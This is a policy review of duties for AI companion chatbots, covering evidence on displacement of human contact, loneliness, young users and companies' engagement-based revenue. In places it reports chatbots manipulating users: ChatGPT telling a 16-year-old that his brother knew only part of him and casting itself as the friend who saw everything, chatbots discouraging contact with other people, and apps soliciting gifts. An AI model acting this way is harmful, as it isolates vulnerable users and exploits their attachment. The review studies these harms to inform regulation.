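# Design duties for AI companions to protect and support users' offline relationships

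## What companion chatbots are and what duties could be placed on them

A companion chatbot is an AI system that converses in a human-like way and can sustain a relationship with a user over many conversations. Some companies sell such systems as companions. Replika offers a character that can act as a friend or partner, and Character.AI lets people talk with fictional personas, celebrities and anime figures, or write their own. A general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini also counts if it can sustain the same kind of relationship. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar definition from earlier research, in which a companion has the social skills to "establish and maintain long-term relationships with users".

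People talk to these systems about their day, their worries and their love lives, and some describe the result as friendship. The policy concern is the effect on users' offline relationships, meaning their relationships with other people, including those they partly keep up by phone or message. Users may give a chatbot time and feeling they would otherwise have given to people, an effect known as displacement. They may also develop emotional dependence, a reliance on the chatbot for support that is hard to reduce or that crowds out other support. Legislators have begun to place duties on operators, the companies that make chatbots available to users. Several laws now forbid conduct that harms relationships, but requirements that operators help users stay in touch with other people are mostly still proposals.

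### How a chatbot comes to feel like a companion

Horton and Wohl coined the term "parasocial interaction" for the one-sided but emotionally charged bonds that audiences form with television and radio personalities. Hwang and colleagues apply the idea to chatbots, but unlike a newsreader, a chatbot responds to what the user just wrote, which makes it easy to confide more. People grow closer as they tell each other personal things, and closer friends tell each other more. Users disclose a great deal to chatbots, including matters they would keep from anyone they know, so there are many opportunities for closeness to grow in the same way.

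The operator gives the chatbot a persona through training or through standing instructions that the user does not see. Many products also let the user choose a name, gender or temperament for it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "relationship-seeking" for behaviour that invites a bond, and divides it into two parts. The first is human-like cues (humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience). The second is behaviour that builds a relationship over time, such as gradual self-disclosure by the chatbot and signs of investment in the user.

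Persistent memory gives the persona a shared history with the user. A language model carries nothing over between conversations on its own, so the app's software stores past messages, or notes about the user, and adds the relevant ones to the model's input. The chatbot can then ask how Tuesday's job interview went. Some apps also send messages first. The software prompts the model to write something while the user is away and delivers it as a phone notification, like a text from a friend.

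Constant availability matters as much as any of this. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, observe that people often want support late at night, during work or just after a quarrel, when friends are asleep, busy or involved in the quarrel. Even when a friend is free, confiding in them carries the risk of embarrassment or of being a burden. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), which draws on a survey of 202 people and 30 interviews with heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika, reports that participants valued human-like qualities such as emotional resonance, as well as endless tolerance and round-the-clock access, which no human can offer. A rule that made chatbots seem less human would not remove the appeal of that tolerance and access.

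Developers commonly train models by collecting judgements of alternative replies and adjusting the model to produce more of the preferred sort, which pushes replies towards whatever users like. Kirk and colleagues point out that these judgements concern brief, isolated exchanges, while people go on using the model for a long time. A warm or flattering reply can win every comparison and still do the user no good over a year. The same researchers put 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had another model, GPT-4.1, score the replies from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking behaviour. Scores rose by about 0.95 points a year. The trend fits their account of training but does not show that training caused it, since companies may also have chosen warmer personas on purpose.

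### Companionship outside companion apps

Most people who turn to AI for company use general-purpose chatbots rather than products designed for companionship. Before a randomised trial of relationship-seeking chatbots, Kirk and colleagues surveyed the 2,028 participants, a sample of UK adults matched to the census. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. General-purpose chatbots were used by 68%, and products designed for companionship by 5%.

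The 68% appears to be a share of the third of adults who had sought companionship. It cannot be a share of all the adults in the sample, because it is twice the proportion who had sought companionship at all. If the 5% has the same base, roughly 22% of the sample had used a general-purpose chatbot for company or support, and fewer than 2% had used a dedicated product. All of these figures may be somewhat high for the country as a whole, since the respondents had signed up for a study that involved talking to an AI.

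American estimates vary widely, mostly because the questions differ. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) classes 27% of adult internet users as "AI companion users", meaning they had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes. Entertainment was one of these purposes, and two-thirds of the group had used a chatbot for it. Only 20% of the group, or about 5% of adult internet users, had turned to one when lonely, and 9% had used one for romantic chat. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) reports a February survey of 5,119 US adults in which one in ten used chatbots for emotional support. Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) puts companionship at 4%, which is close to Elon's figure for loneliness, though Pew's question was narrower. Among adults under 30, the share using chatbots for emotional support rises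 to one in five, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

Among Elon's 27%, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI. The dedicated app had a much smaller audience than the general one, though these figures cover any use and don't show which product people confided in. About 31% of the group considered their chatbot a friend, and another 15% called the relationship more complicated than that. When asked whom they would rather talk to, 59% chose friends and family and 11% chose AI.

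Shi and colleagues explain how a tool for office work comes to fill this role. A worker asks for help with a tense email and vents about the colleague who provoked it. Someone drafting an apology admits to feeling guilty about a fight with a partner. The chatbot responds to the feeling as well as the task, and the user enjoys this and finds it easier to confide again. By the companies' own reports, about 3% of interactions with ChatGPT and Claude involve emotional support, a small share of a very large total. Conversely, some of the Replika users in *She's Like a Person but Better* used their companion as a writing assistant.

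An experiment by Hwang and colleagues suggests that the bond depends only partly on the product. They recruited 110 people who already had AI companions and had them talk once a week for four weeks to a plain chatbot without any companion design. At first the participants saw it quite differently from their own companions, but from the third week their perceptions of the two began to converge. The result shows that people who already have AI companions carry their way of relating over to a new system. People without one might react differently.

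### Young users

In the widest recent survey of young people, Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital questioned people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between 28 May and 21 August 2026. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) gives the sample as more than 16,000, while *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade-press report, gives the exact count as 15,925. Of these, 82% had used AI to look things up, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Almost half of the Australians who had an AI companion rated the relationship as high-quality, compared with 12% in Poland, and in most countries a middling rating was the most common.

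About 93% of the same respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Since 33% had an AI companion, at least 26% must have had both, which is nearly four in five of those with an AI companion. The typical young user of an AI companion is therefore not friendless, although the survey does not show how much time users give to each kind of friendship.

The best figures for younger children are American, and they mostly cover AI use of any kind. In June 2026 Common Sense Media (2026), a non-profit that studies children's media use, published a survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17. In it, 86% used AI, nearly a quarter used it daily, and more than four in ten said no parent or guardian had ever talked with them about AI safety. A separate survey of 1,211 children of the same ages followed in October. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion*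 (2026) reports that nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds had used one, including more than a third of 9-year-olds, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. Chatterjee's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) gives the share by age 13 as nearly three-quarters. Most of the children said they used chatbots for homework and when stressed, lonely or anxious.

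An older, much-quoted figure from Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (July 2025) does concern companions. It counts teenagers who had ever tried one, and 80% of teens in that survey still put real friendships first. Robb's definition for Common Sense Media's research on companions covers chatting about one's day, talking through feelings and role-play with fictional characters, but not homework helpers, so it would include a teenager who once chatted with a cartoon character for fun.

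### What the surveys can show about loneliness

In the Gallup survey, people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Local News Matters' *Kids increasingly turn to AI before adults for help* (2026) reports that in Common Sense Media's June survey, lonelier children used AI more often for social and emotional support. Children who had a harder time making friends were also more likely to use it to practise social skills or discuss personal problems.

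At least three explanations fit these findings. Lonely people may seek out chatbots, chatbot use may make people lonelier, or something else may lead to both. Gallup's researchers wrote that they could not tell from their data which of these applied, or whether AI companionship supplements or replaces human relationships. They did find one possible common cause, the lack of a trusted adult outside the family. Young people without such an adult were more likely to have no friendships of any kind, in person, online or with AI, even after the researchers adjusted for country, age, gender and the quality of the relationship with parents. Circumstances that affect friendship in general could easily affect loneliness and chatbot use too.

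Survey questions about dependence have a similar limit. In the June survey, 20% of children who used AI, and 42% of those who used it daily, said it would be difficult to stop for a month. The reason may be attachment to the AI or a need for help with homework. Surveys like this are good for establishing how many people could be affected, how old they are and which products they use. Researchers need experiments, or studies that follow the same people over time, to distinguish between the explanations for loneliness.

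### Three kinds of duty

Proposals and laws in this field ask for quite different things of an operator, and the evidence each one needs differs accordingly.

**Duties not to harm relationships** forbid particular conduct. One example is a ban on discouraging users from talking to other people. 6% of Elon's companion users said their chatbot did this at times. Shi and colleagues cite the Senate testimony of the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In one message, the chatbot told him that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see" and presented itself as the friend who had seen everything. A legislator can justify banning such messages without settling how much chatbot use is too much, because the message itself is the breach. An investigator can look for it in a transcript.

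**Duties to limit use** restrict the amount or intensity of the relationship, regardless of what the chatbot writes. Shi and colleagues propose capping memory across sessions in emotionally supportive conversations, arguing that such memory builds familiarity and speeds up attachment. Limits are harder to justify because the case for them depends on showing that use beyond some level does damage. They also restrict people who benefit. One of Elon's respondents, isolated by poor health, wrote of relying on AI "to fulfill my social needs".

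**Duties to support contact with other people** require the operator to do something helpful. The usual example is a prompt that redirects users to other people. Shi and colleagues want chatbots to encourage users, at intervals, to share the same concern with a friend, a relative or a mental health professional. This assumes the user has someone to turn to. Most young people in the Gallup survey did, but another of Elon's respondents, who chats with AI when bored, wrote, "I have no friends." An operator can also display the prompt as required without the user ever talking to a friend.

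One feature can serve two of these purposes. A break reminder that suggests phoning a friend limits use and supports contact at once.

### Ways to impose a duty

A legislature can write the duty into a statute. California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to Californians to disclose that the chatbot is an AI where a reasonable person could be misled, and to adopt protections for vulnerable users. A legislature can also empower a regulator to make detailed rules and revise them as products change. Shi and colleagues propose compulsory, published audits of whether heavy emotional use is associated with declining human contact. Regulatory rules would suit this proposal because someone has to specify what the auditors measure.

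Courts impose duties after the fact. When a family sues over a death or an injury, a judge or jury may have to decide what the company owed the user, and other operators respond to the decision or anticipate it. A company can also bind itself through its own policy. Character.AI stopped open-ended chat for minors in November 2025, after lawsuits that alleged links to teenagers' suicides, so litigation can lead to new company policy well before any verdict. A company can reverse such a policy at any time unless a law or a settlement prevents it. Outside bodies also try to influence these choices. Digital Wellness Lab's *Recommendations for Industry* uses a survey of nearly 3,000 adolescents in the United States, Brazil and France to offer non-binding design advice to product and safety teams.

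## Evidence on whether chatbots take the place of human contact

In 1998 Kraut and colleagues asked whether the internet was reducing its users' social involvement and well-being. Researchers now ask the same question about companion chatbots. The displacement hypothesis is that using a chatbot reduces a person's contact with other people, and that the lost contact leaves that person worse off.

Users can lose closeness with friends as well as time with them. Someone may see friends as often as before but stop confiding in them. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, suggests that users may give a chatbot the care they would have given to a friend or relative, because some companions express needs and distress of their own. De Freitas offers this as a prediction for researchers to test.

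As with loneliness, losing contact with others may lead to chatbot use rather than result from it. Practising on a chatbot may also make people more confident with others. A study could settle the matter by assigning some people to use a chatbot and others to go without, then recording how much time each group spends with other people over many months. Each study so far has done only part of this.

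### Surveys that follow users for a year

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring whether chatbots displace human contact. They surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about 12 months later. They measured engagement by how intensively people used chatbots, how much they used them for companionship, and how much they disclosed to them. At the follow-up, they also asked how much time per day participants had spent with other people in person during the past week. They measured well-being by averaging six ratings, which were life satisfaction, good feelings, bad feelings, loneliness, belonging and social support.

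The researchers express their results in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers spread around the average. Participants whose use was one standard deviation more intensive at follow-up spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people in person. One standard deviation more in-person time went with well-being about 0.14 standard deviations higher. Multiplying the two gives the part of the link between use and well-being that runs through in-person contact:

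−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

The displacement path is small. Judging by the spread of the answers, one standard deviation of well-being is about 1.4 points on the study's seven-point scale, so the path amounts to roughly 0.03 of a point. The results for companionship use and self-disclosure were almost the same.

The product of two fractions is always smaller in size than either of them. For a law about relationships, the first fraction, the −0.17 link between chatbot use and in-person time, may matter more than the product, because a legislator could object to people losing time with friends whether or not their well-being scores fell. But that link is also modest. Squaring −0.17 suggests that differences in chatbot use are associated with only about 3% of the variation in in-person time. The true figure could be somewhat larger, because a single question answered from memory is an imprecise measure,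 which usually pulls such estimates towards zero.

Zhang and colleagues' coefficients do not support their conclusion that lower in-person contact mainly explains the link between chatbot engagement and lower well-being. With in-person time in the model, intensive use had a direct association with well-being of −0.06, more than twice the size of the association through lower in-person contact (displacement). The direct estimate was not statistically significant, but that does not show the association is zero. If both estimates are taken at face value, displacement accounts for a little over a quarter of the total association.

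It is harder to establish what caused what, because the calculation uses chatbot use, in-person time and well-being as participants reported them in the same follow-up survey. A user might move to a new city, lose the company of old friends, feel worse and start talking to a chatbot every evening. The move would have caused all three changes, but the user's answers would look the same as if the chatbot had replaced the friends. Low mood could also lead someone to avoid friends and use a chatbot more. The researchers adjusted for well-being a year earlier, which accounts for long-standing differences between people but not for events during the year. They had not asked about in-person time in the first survey, so they could not check whether anyone's contact with people had fallen.

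This objection applies less to earlier use, which had no significant direct association with later well-being. Zhang and colleagues argue that earlier use affects well-being through continued use, because people who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so a year later, and use at that point was associated with lower well-being. The association between later use and well-being again relies on answers from a single survey. The measures also overlap somewhat. Three of the six well-being ratings concern loneliness, belonging and support, so people with more company would score higher almost by definition.

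Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the survey platform. Heavier users and people with higher well-being were less likely to come back. The researchers' statistical corrections could account only for the differences they had measured. Of those who returned, 108 had stopped using chatbots altogether, which shows that many people quit without help. The main results were similar whether or not these 108 people were included.

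*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) provides better evidence on whether social chatbot use or emotional isolation changes first. Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times over a year. When people increased their social use of chatbots, they tended to report more emotional isolation four months later. Emotional isolation also predicted later increases in use.

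In 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, Folk called both effects small and about equal in size. He cautioned against calling the pattern a spiral, since other changes in people's lives could make them both lonelier and keener on chatbots. The result also depends on the measure. A single question measured emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling disconnected. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution in drawing strong conclusions from it.

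Their survey makes it more plausible that chatbot use comes before some of the loneliness and that loneliness comes before some of the use. It does not show that users saw less of other people in between, because it measured how people felt and not whom they spent time with. Folk thinks people may be talking to AI in place of a person who would have been more rewarding, and the results are consistent with that.

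### Trials that assign people to chatbots

A randomised trial can separate cause from effect because it assigns people to conditions by chance. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reports one of the larger trials in this area. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice. The main outcomes were loneliness, socialising with people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with harmful consequences.

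In the revised version of the paper, the assigned conditions had no significant effect on these outcomes. The first version, from March 2025, reported that people with a voice chatbot ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than people with text, after adjusting for time spent. That adjustment weakens the comparison because the assigned condition affected how long people used the chatbot. People with the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, and people with text averaged 4.4. Someone who spends six minutes a day on the text version is therefore keener than most text users, while someone who spends six minutes on the expressive voice is typical. Comparing these two people mixes the effect of the voice with differences in how keen they were.

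Participants also chose how far to go beyond the five minutes, and their daily averages ranged from about one minute to nearly 28. Those who spent more time finished the month lonelier, socialised less with people, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use, even after adjustment for their starting scores. The associations were small. The largest coefficient was 0.10, for emotional dependence, and the coefficient for socialising was −0.05. Time spent was not randomly assigned, so this part of the trial has the same weakness as a survey. A participant having a bad month might both see fewer people and talk more to ChatGPT.

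Across the whole sample, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether chatbot use caused these changes. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as other possible causes.

Shi and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the trial, studied whether the same 981 people would rather turn to a person or an AI with a personal problem. Participants had answered this question at the start and end of the month. Among those assigned personal conversations, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those free to choose their topics, preference for humans fell by 5.4% and preference for AI rose by 9.5%. Neither preference changed much among those assigned non-personal topics.

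This result is compatible with the lack of significant effects on loneliness and socialising. People can decide that a chatbot is a good place to take a problem before they change how often they see their friends, and five minutes a day for a month is unlikely to change someone's social life much. The socialising scale would also miss some changes that matter, such as when a woman still has dinner with her sister every week but no longer tells her about trouble at home.

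The two analyses also differ in that the test of assigned conditions compares groups with one another, while Shi and colleagues describe the change within each group. They found almost no change after non-personal conversations, which suggests that the topic explains the change, but they give no statistical test of the difference between groups. They also acknowledge that stated preferences may not match what people do. Their finding is best read as an early sign that people may come to confide less in others, and a follow-up some months later could show whether they did.

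In another small trial, Chandra and colleagues encouraged 89 people to use a chatbot socially and emotionally for five weeks, and compared them with 60 who used AI and the internet as usual. The first group grew more attached to their chatbots but not more dependent on them, and came to like spending time with other people more. This differs from Shi and colleagues' result but does not contradict it, since someone can enjoy company more and still prefer to discuss a personal problem with a machine. It shows why a shift in whom people confide in should not be taken as a general withdrawal from other people.

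*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 adults either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (a scale covering friendships, family relationships and belonging) or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. The Replika group reported a stronger desire for company and support after one and two weeks, but the difference had disappeared by the end of the study. This temporary difference is hard to interpret because wanting company could mean either more interest in people or more unmet need.

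People who saw Replika as more human-like reported larger, mostly positive effects on their relationships. Their scores on the social health scale showed no matching change, so some of the benefit may have been in how they saw their relationships. The chatbot was also less habit-forming than the games. In a follow-up survey four weeks after the trial, 22% of respondents from the Replika group had kept using it, compared with 62% from the word-game group.

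The trial is good evidence against large, rapid harm to the average adult, but it could easily have missed a smaller effect. With just under 80 people in each group, a trial has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.45 standard deviations, and a much lower chance of detecting one as small as the −0.17 that Zhang and colleagues found for in-person time. Participants also spent little time with the chatbot. In the first survey of Character.AI users, who had chosen the product themselves, the average answer on daily use fell between "10 to 30 minutes" and "31 to 60 minutes". Trials that assign five or ten minutes to mostly new users are weak evidence about people who chat for three hours every night.

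It is also unclear who is most at risk. Guingrich and Graziano divided the Replika group by loneliness, self-esteem, mental health and similar measures, and found that the more vulnerable members reported no greater effect on their relationships, but there were only 31 of them. An earlier study from the Stanford group behind the Character.AI research found lower well-being among people with limited social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). That study surveyed people only once, so their low well-being may have preceded their use of AI companions.

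### Relief from loneliness

Talking to a chatbot can make people feel less lonely right after the conversation. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) assigned people to spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, texting with another person, using YouTube or doing nothing. Average loneliness on a 100-point scale fell from 33.5 to 26.8 after the chatbot and from 38.4 to 31.3 after the human conversation. It did not change significantly after YouTube, and it rose among people who did nothing. Participants felt less lonely after the chatbot than they had expected.

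The groups were small, with 54 people in the chatbot group and 46 in the human one. The researchers excluded about half of the 601 people they recruited for failing a comprehension check, though the results held when they put those people back in. The human partner was a stranger from the same online work platform, so the experiment did not compare a chatbot with a friend. Within those limits, it shows that the relief is real and can appear even with a version of GPT-3, which is far weaker than the models people use now.

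In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot every day for a week, and it continued to reduce loneliness. The benefit did not build up from one session to the next, and De Freitas's later review describes the relief as acute rather than durable. Such relief may help someone get through a bad evening, or it may remove the discomfort that would have prompted a call to a friend. The experiment could not distinguish these effects, because the researchers asked participants to avoid other social activity during each 15-minute session.

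Researchers at the University of British Columbia (UBC) tested whether daily conversations over two weeks reduce loneliness. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, they assigned 296 first-semester students to text a randomly chosen fellow student, chat with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or write a one-sentence journal entry every day. Li's (2025) thesis on the experiment, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, says the team registered its plan in advance and based Sam's support on principles from relationship science. Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer and by about 2% in each of the other groups, 404 Media reports. Only the fall in the peer group was significant.

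Sam did improve students' mood more than journaling did, and it expressed more empathy than the human partners. Students were more likely to return empathy when talking to a person. Li suggests that this exchange may be what the chatbot lacks, since users can receive support from it but have no real chance to give any back. Students paired with a peer were also the most likely to keep up the habit after the study ended.

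De Freitas objects that the paired students had met briefly face to face beforehand, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. The face-to-face meeting may help explain why a stranger did better here than in the 15-minute experiment. A student at the same university could become a friend or introduce other people, which an anonymous online worker is unlikely to do. That possibility is much of the value of human contact for a new student, so it is fair to include it in the comparison.

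The UBC experiment therefore shows what people could lose by talking to a chatbot instead of a peer, but it does not show that they make that exchange. The researchers stress that they found no evidence that the chatbot made anyone lonelier. They also note that students have many chances to meet people, and that chatbots might be more useful to someone isolated, such as an elderly person living alone. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn, the senior researcher, compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving but do not replace better food.

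Some designs may even increase human contact. In another experiment, Dunn and colleagues asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with AI, and the rest used AI for something unrelated. Those who prepared were more likely to have the conversation. De Freitas also cites a six-week trial in which students with a wellness-oriented companion became less lonely, and felt more connected to their university, than students with no programme. That comparison may overstate the companion's benefit, since any pleasant daily activity might have helped. The Dunn experiment is more persuasive because both groups used AI and the outcome was a conversation with another person.

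### How users describe displacement

Interviews can show what replacing human contact involves day to day, while surveys and trials give averages. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. One got into the habit of texting her companion every night after studying and said, "I stopped going on calls with my friends." Another chatted from waking until sleeping, skipped classes and stopped studying for exams.

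Others described losing interest in human contact rather than time for it. One woman said that taking her troubles to her AI companion first made her "less interested in talking to my boyfriend", and called him the "biggest victim". A student who worried about bothering busy friends felt after a chat that "I got my socialization for the day". The student had also become used to constant validation and now found it harder to comfort other people. These accounts resemble the change in preference that Shi and colleagues measured, and suggest how someone could talk less to a friend without quarrelling or deciding to break contact.

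Several participants had turned to AI because they already lacked human support. One had fallen out with her father, another had an emotionally abusive mother, and a third had no family nearby and found it hard to connect with her peers. For them, the chatbot did not obviously replace human support. One woman started using a companion app after a break-up and deleted it about two months later, when she was spending more time with friends and no longer needed the distraction.

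Displacement and benefit can also occur in the same person. The woman who gave up calls with her friends later said that her companion's encouragement had made her more confident when she started college, and that she had made many good friends there. A survey during her exams would have recorded displacement, but one the following term might have recorded a benefit. Chen and Hiniker recruited largely through online communities for AI companions and had no comparison group, so their interviews cannot show how common these experiences are. The interviews do show that a single measurement can mislead, and that users' friends and partners, whom none of the surveys questioned, may also be harmed.

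### How little of this concerns minors

Nearly all of this evidence comes from adults. The Character.AI users were aged 18 to 90, and the participants in the Replika trial were 18 to 72. The average age was about 40 in the MIT and OpenAI trial and 41 in the 15-minute experiment on loneliness. Folk and Dunn surveyed adults, and the trial by Kirk and colleagues enrolled only adults. Of the experiments, the one with first-semester students at UBC came closest to studying adolescents.

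The evidence on minors comes mainly from one-off surveys. In Common Sense Media's 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers, as De Freitas summarises it, about a third had at some point chosen an AI companion over a real person for a serious conversation, and 18% used one to practise social interactions. The first figure is the closest thing to a measure of displacement among teenagers, but it includes those who did this only once and does not show whether a suitable person was available. Zhang and colleagues cite Herbener and Damholdt's study of Danish high-school students among research linking chatbot use to loneliness, problematic reliance or less offline social life.

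Effects on minors could be larger or smaller than on adults. De Freitas considers adolescents especially vulnerable because their social sensitivity develops before their impulse control, and they are still learning how to keep a friendship going through boredom and disagreement. But most adolescents see classmates every school day whether or not they make an effort, which protects some of their contact with people. Adults who live alone can't count on that. No trial has yet tested which of these factors matters more, so lawmakers who restrict companion chatbots for minors have to rely on evidence about adults and on individual cases such as Adam Raine's.

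## How companion companies earn money from engagement

In *Counterfeit Companionship*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, Claypool (2026) argues that companion businesses have strong reasons to maximise the number of users, the time they spend and the personal information they disclose. The strength of each reason depends on who pays the company and for what. An operator that sells advertising loses money when a user logs off an hour earlier, while one that charges a flat monthly fee loses nothing unless the user cancels. The same legal duty could therefore cost one company far more of its revenue than another.

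### What each source of revenue rewards

A subscriber on a flat plan pays the same for ten minutes of chat a day as for four hours. Revenue depends on how many users subscribe and how long they stay, so the operator wants to retain them. More chatting helps indirectly, since people who open an app every day are probably slower to cancel, but it also costs the operator money because the model has to generate every reply. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) notes that computing costs rise with every conversation. The most profitable subscriber is attached enough to renew but doesn't chat much.

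Paid relationship features tie revenue more closely to users' attachment to their companions. Replika charged for romantic role-play, and xAI released a companion mode with flirtatious animated characters for paying subscribers to its chatbot, Grok. People buy these features because they want more from the relationship, so the company profits first from their attachment and then from keeping them as customers. Restricting simulated romance could end this revenue, but limiting the time users spend with a companion would barely affect it.

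The effect of in-app purchases depends on what is for sale. Some apps sell credits that users spend on messages or images, so revenue rises almost directly with use. A user can buy the companion a virtual gift in a brief moment of affection or guilt, so gift sales reward operators for emotional pressure more than for long sessions. *SB 1119* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on children's use of companion chatbots, describes a proposed requirement that operators stop chatbots from soliciting gifts or other spending from children.

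Advertising is the revenue source most simply tied to time spent in the app. The longer users spend there, the more ads the company can show them, and it earns no more ad revenue from users who stop using the app.

Conversation data is harder to value. Operators can train models on users' chats, which makes the product better at similar conversations. New users and candid disclosures probably improve a model more than another hour of chat from a long-time user, so the data's value does not rise in proportion to time spent chatting. Chats can also help advertisers choose whom to target. Claypool writes that OpenAI, Snap and Meta have all announced plans to use chat data commercially in similar ways. Rules on data use would affect this income more than a time limit would.

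### The figures from Character.AI's bankruptcy

The most detailed public accounts of a companion business come from a bankruptcy court. Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 on 12 October 2026. This lets the company keep operating while a court supervises its sale. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports the figures that the company's chief executive, Colin Adams, gave in a sworn declaration on 13 October.

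The company took in $5.3 million in August 2026, $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from advertising. Subscription revenue had grown from $0.6 million in January 2024. Advertising revenue had grown faster, from $0.5 million in July 2025, the first full month of ads. The company was still losing $8–9 million a month.

Revenue and losses imply monthly costs of $13.3–14.3 million. Computing made up 45% of costs. If that share held in August, computing cost at least $6 million, more than the company's revenue. If only non-paying users saw ads, computing for those users cost more than the ads brought in, unless subscribers accounted for roughly 60% of the computing. That is unlikely, because only about 139,000 of the millions of users were subscribers at the last reported count, in December 2024. Extra minutes from non-paying users therefore probably added to the losses, although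 some computing costs may have been fixed by contract.

Adams put average use at about 120 minutes a day among about 12 million monthly users. An earlier chief executive, Karandeep Anand, had put the figures at 80 minutes and 20 million. The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* compared Anand's 80 minutes with 95 for TikTok, 84 for YouTube and 70 for Instagram. The average may have risen because lighter users left, or because the company changed how it counted. Rijo points out that it is unclear from the declaration whether the 120-minute figure dates from before or after the company ended open-ended chat for minors.

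Both averages are much higher than in Zhang and colleagues' survey, where respondents typically reported using chatbots for well under an hour a day. Survey volunteers may be lighter users, and a few people who chat all day can pull an average up. A regulator choosing a time limit would need to know how use varies between people, because the limit affects only people who would exceed it.

Retention is the most important figure for a subscription business, but the public knows less about it than about any other. The declaration gives no subscriber count, so outsiders cannot work out how many subscribers cancel each month.

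Users' conversations also became an issue in the sale. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*, reports that a coalition of state attorneys general wants any buyer to honour users' opt-outs. The coalition cited 2.1 million American accounts whose holders had declared they were under 18. A company's promises about intimate data protect users less if a new owner can drop them.

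### An illustrative time limit

The companies and figures in this example are invented. Two companies each have 100,000 users. Half of the users chat for 40 minutes a day and half for 160, which averages 100 minutes a day, or 50 hours in a 30-day month. The first company sells a $10 monthly subscription to 5,000 of its users and shows no ads. The second charges nothing and earns one cent from advertising for each hour of use. Both take in $50,000 a month:

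5,000 × $10 = $50,000

100,000 × 50 × $0.01 = $50,000

Advertising could plausibly earn one cent per hour of use. Character.AI's advertising in August would have earned about that much if a third of its monthly users were active on a given day, for 120 minutes each.

If a law limited everyone to 60 minutes a day, it wouldn't affect the lighter users, but the heavier ones would drop from 160 minutes to 60. Average use would fall from 100 minutes to 50, which would immediately halve advertising revenue. Subscription revenue would stay the same until someone cancelled. A two-hour limit, the daily maximum for children in the July 2026 version of SB 1119, would cut advertising revenue by 20%.

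The longer-term effect depends on how many customers leave. If 8% leave each month, the average customer stays for 1 ÷ 0.08 = 12.5 months. If frustration with the limit raises that rate to 10%, the average stay falls to 10 months. Multiplying the length of stay by monthly revenue gives what each customer is worth:

| | Revenue per subscriber | Advertising revenue per user |
|---|---|---|
| No limit, 8% leave each month | $125 | $6.25 |
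| 60-minute limit, 8% leave each month | $125 | $3.13 |
| 60-minute limit, 10% leave each month | $100 | $2.50 |

With the higher departure rate, the subscription company loses 20% of its revenue per customer and the advertising company loses 60%. The subscription company would lose half only if cancellations doubled to 16% a month. Cancellations could double if most subscribers are heavy users, which is quite likely because people who chat for hours have the most reason to pay. The advertising company might lose less than the table shows if advertisers paid more for each slot when fewer were available.

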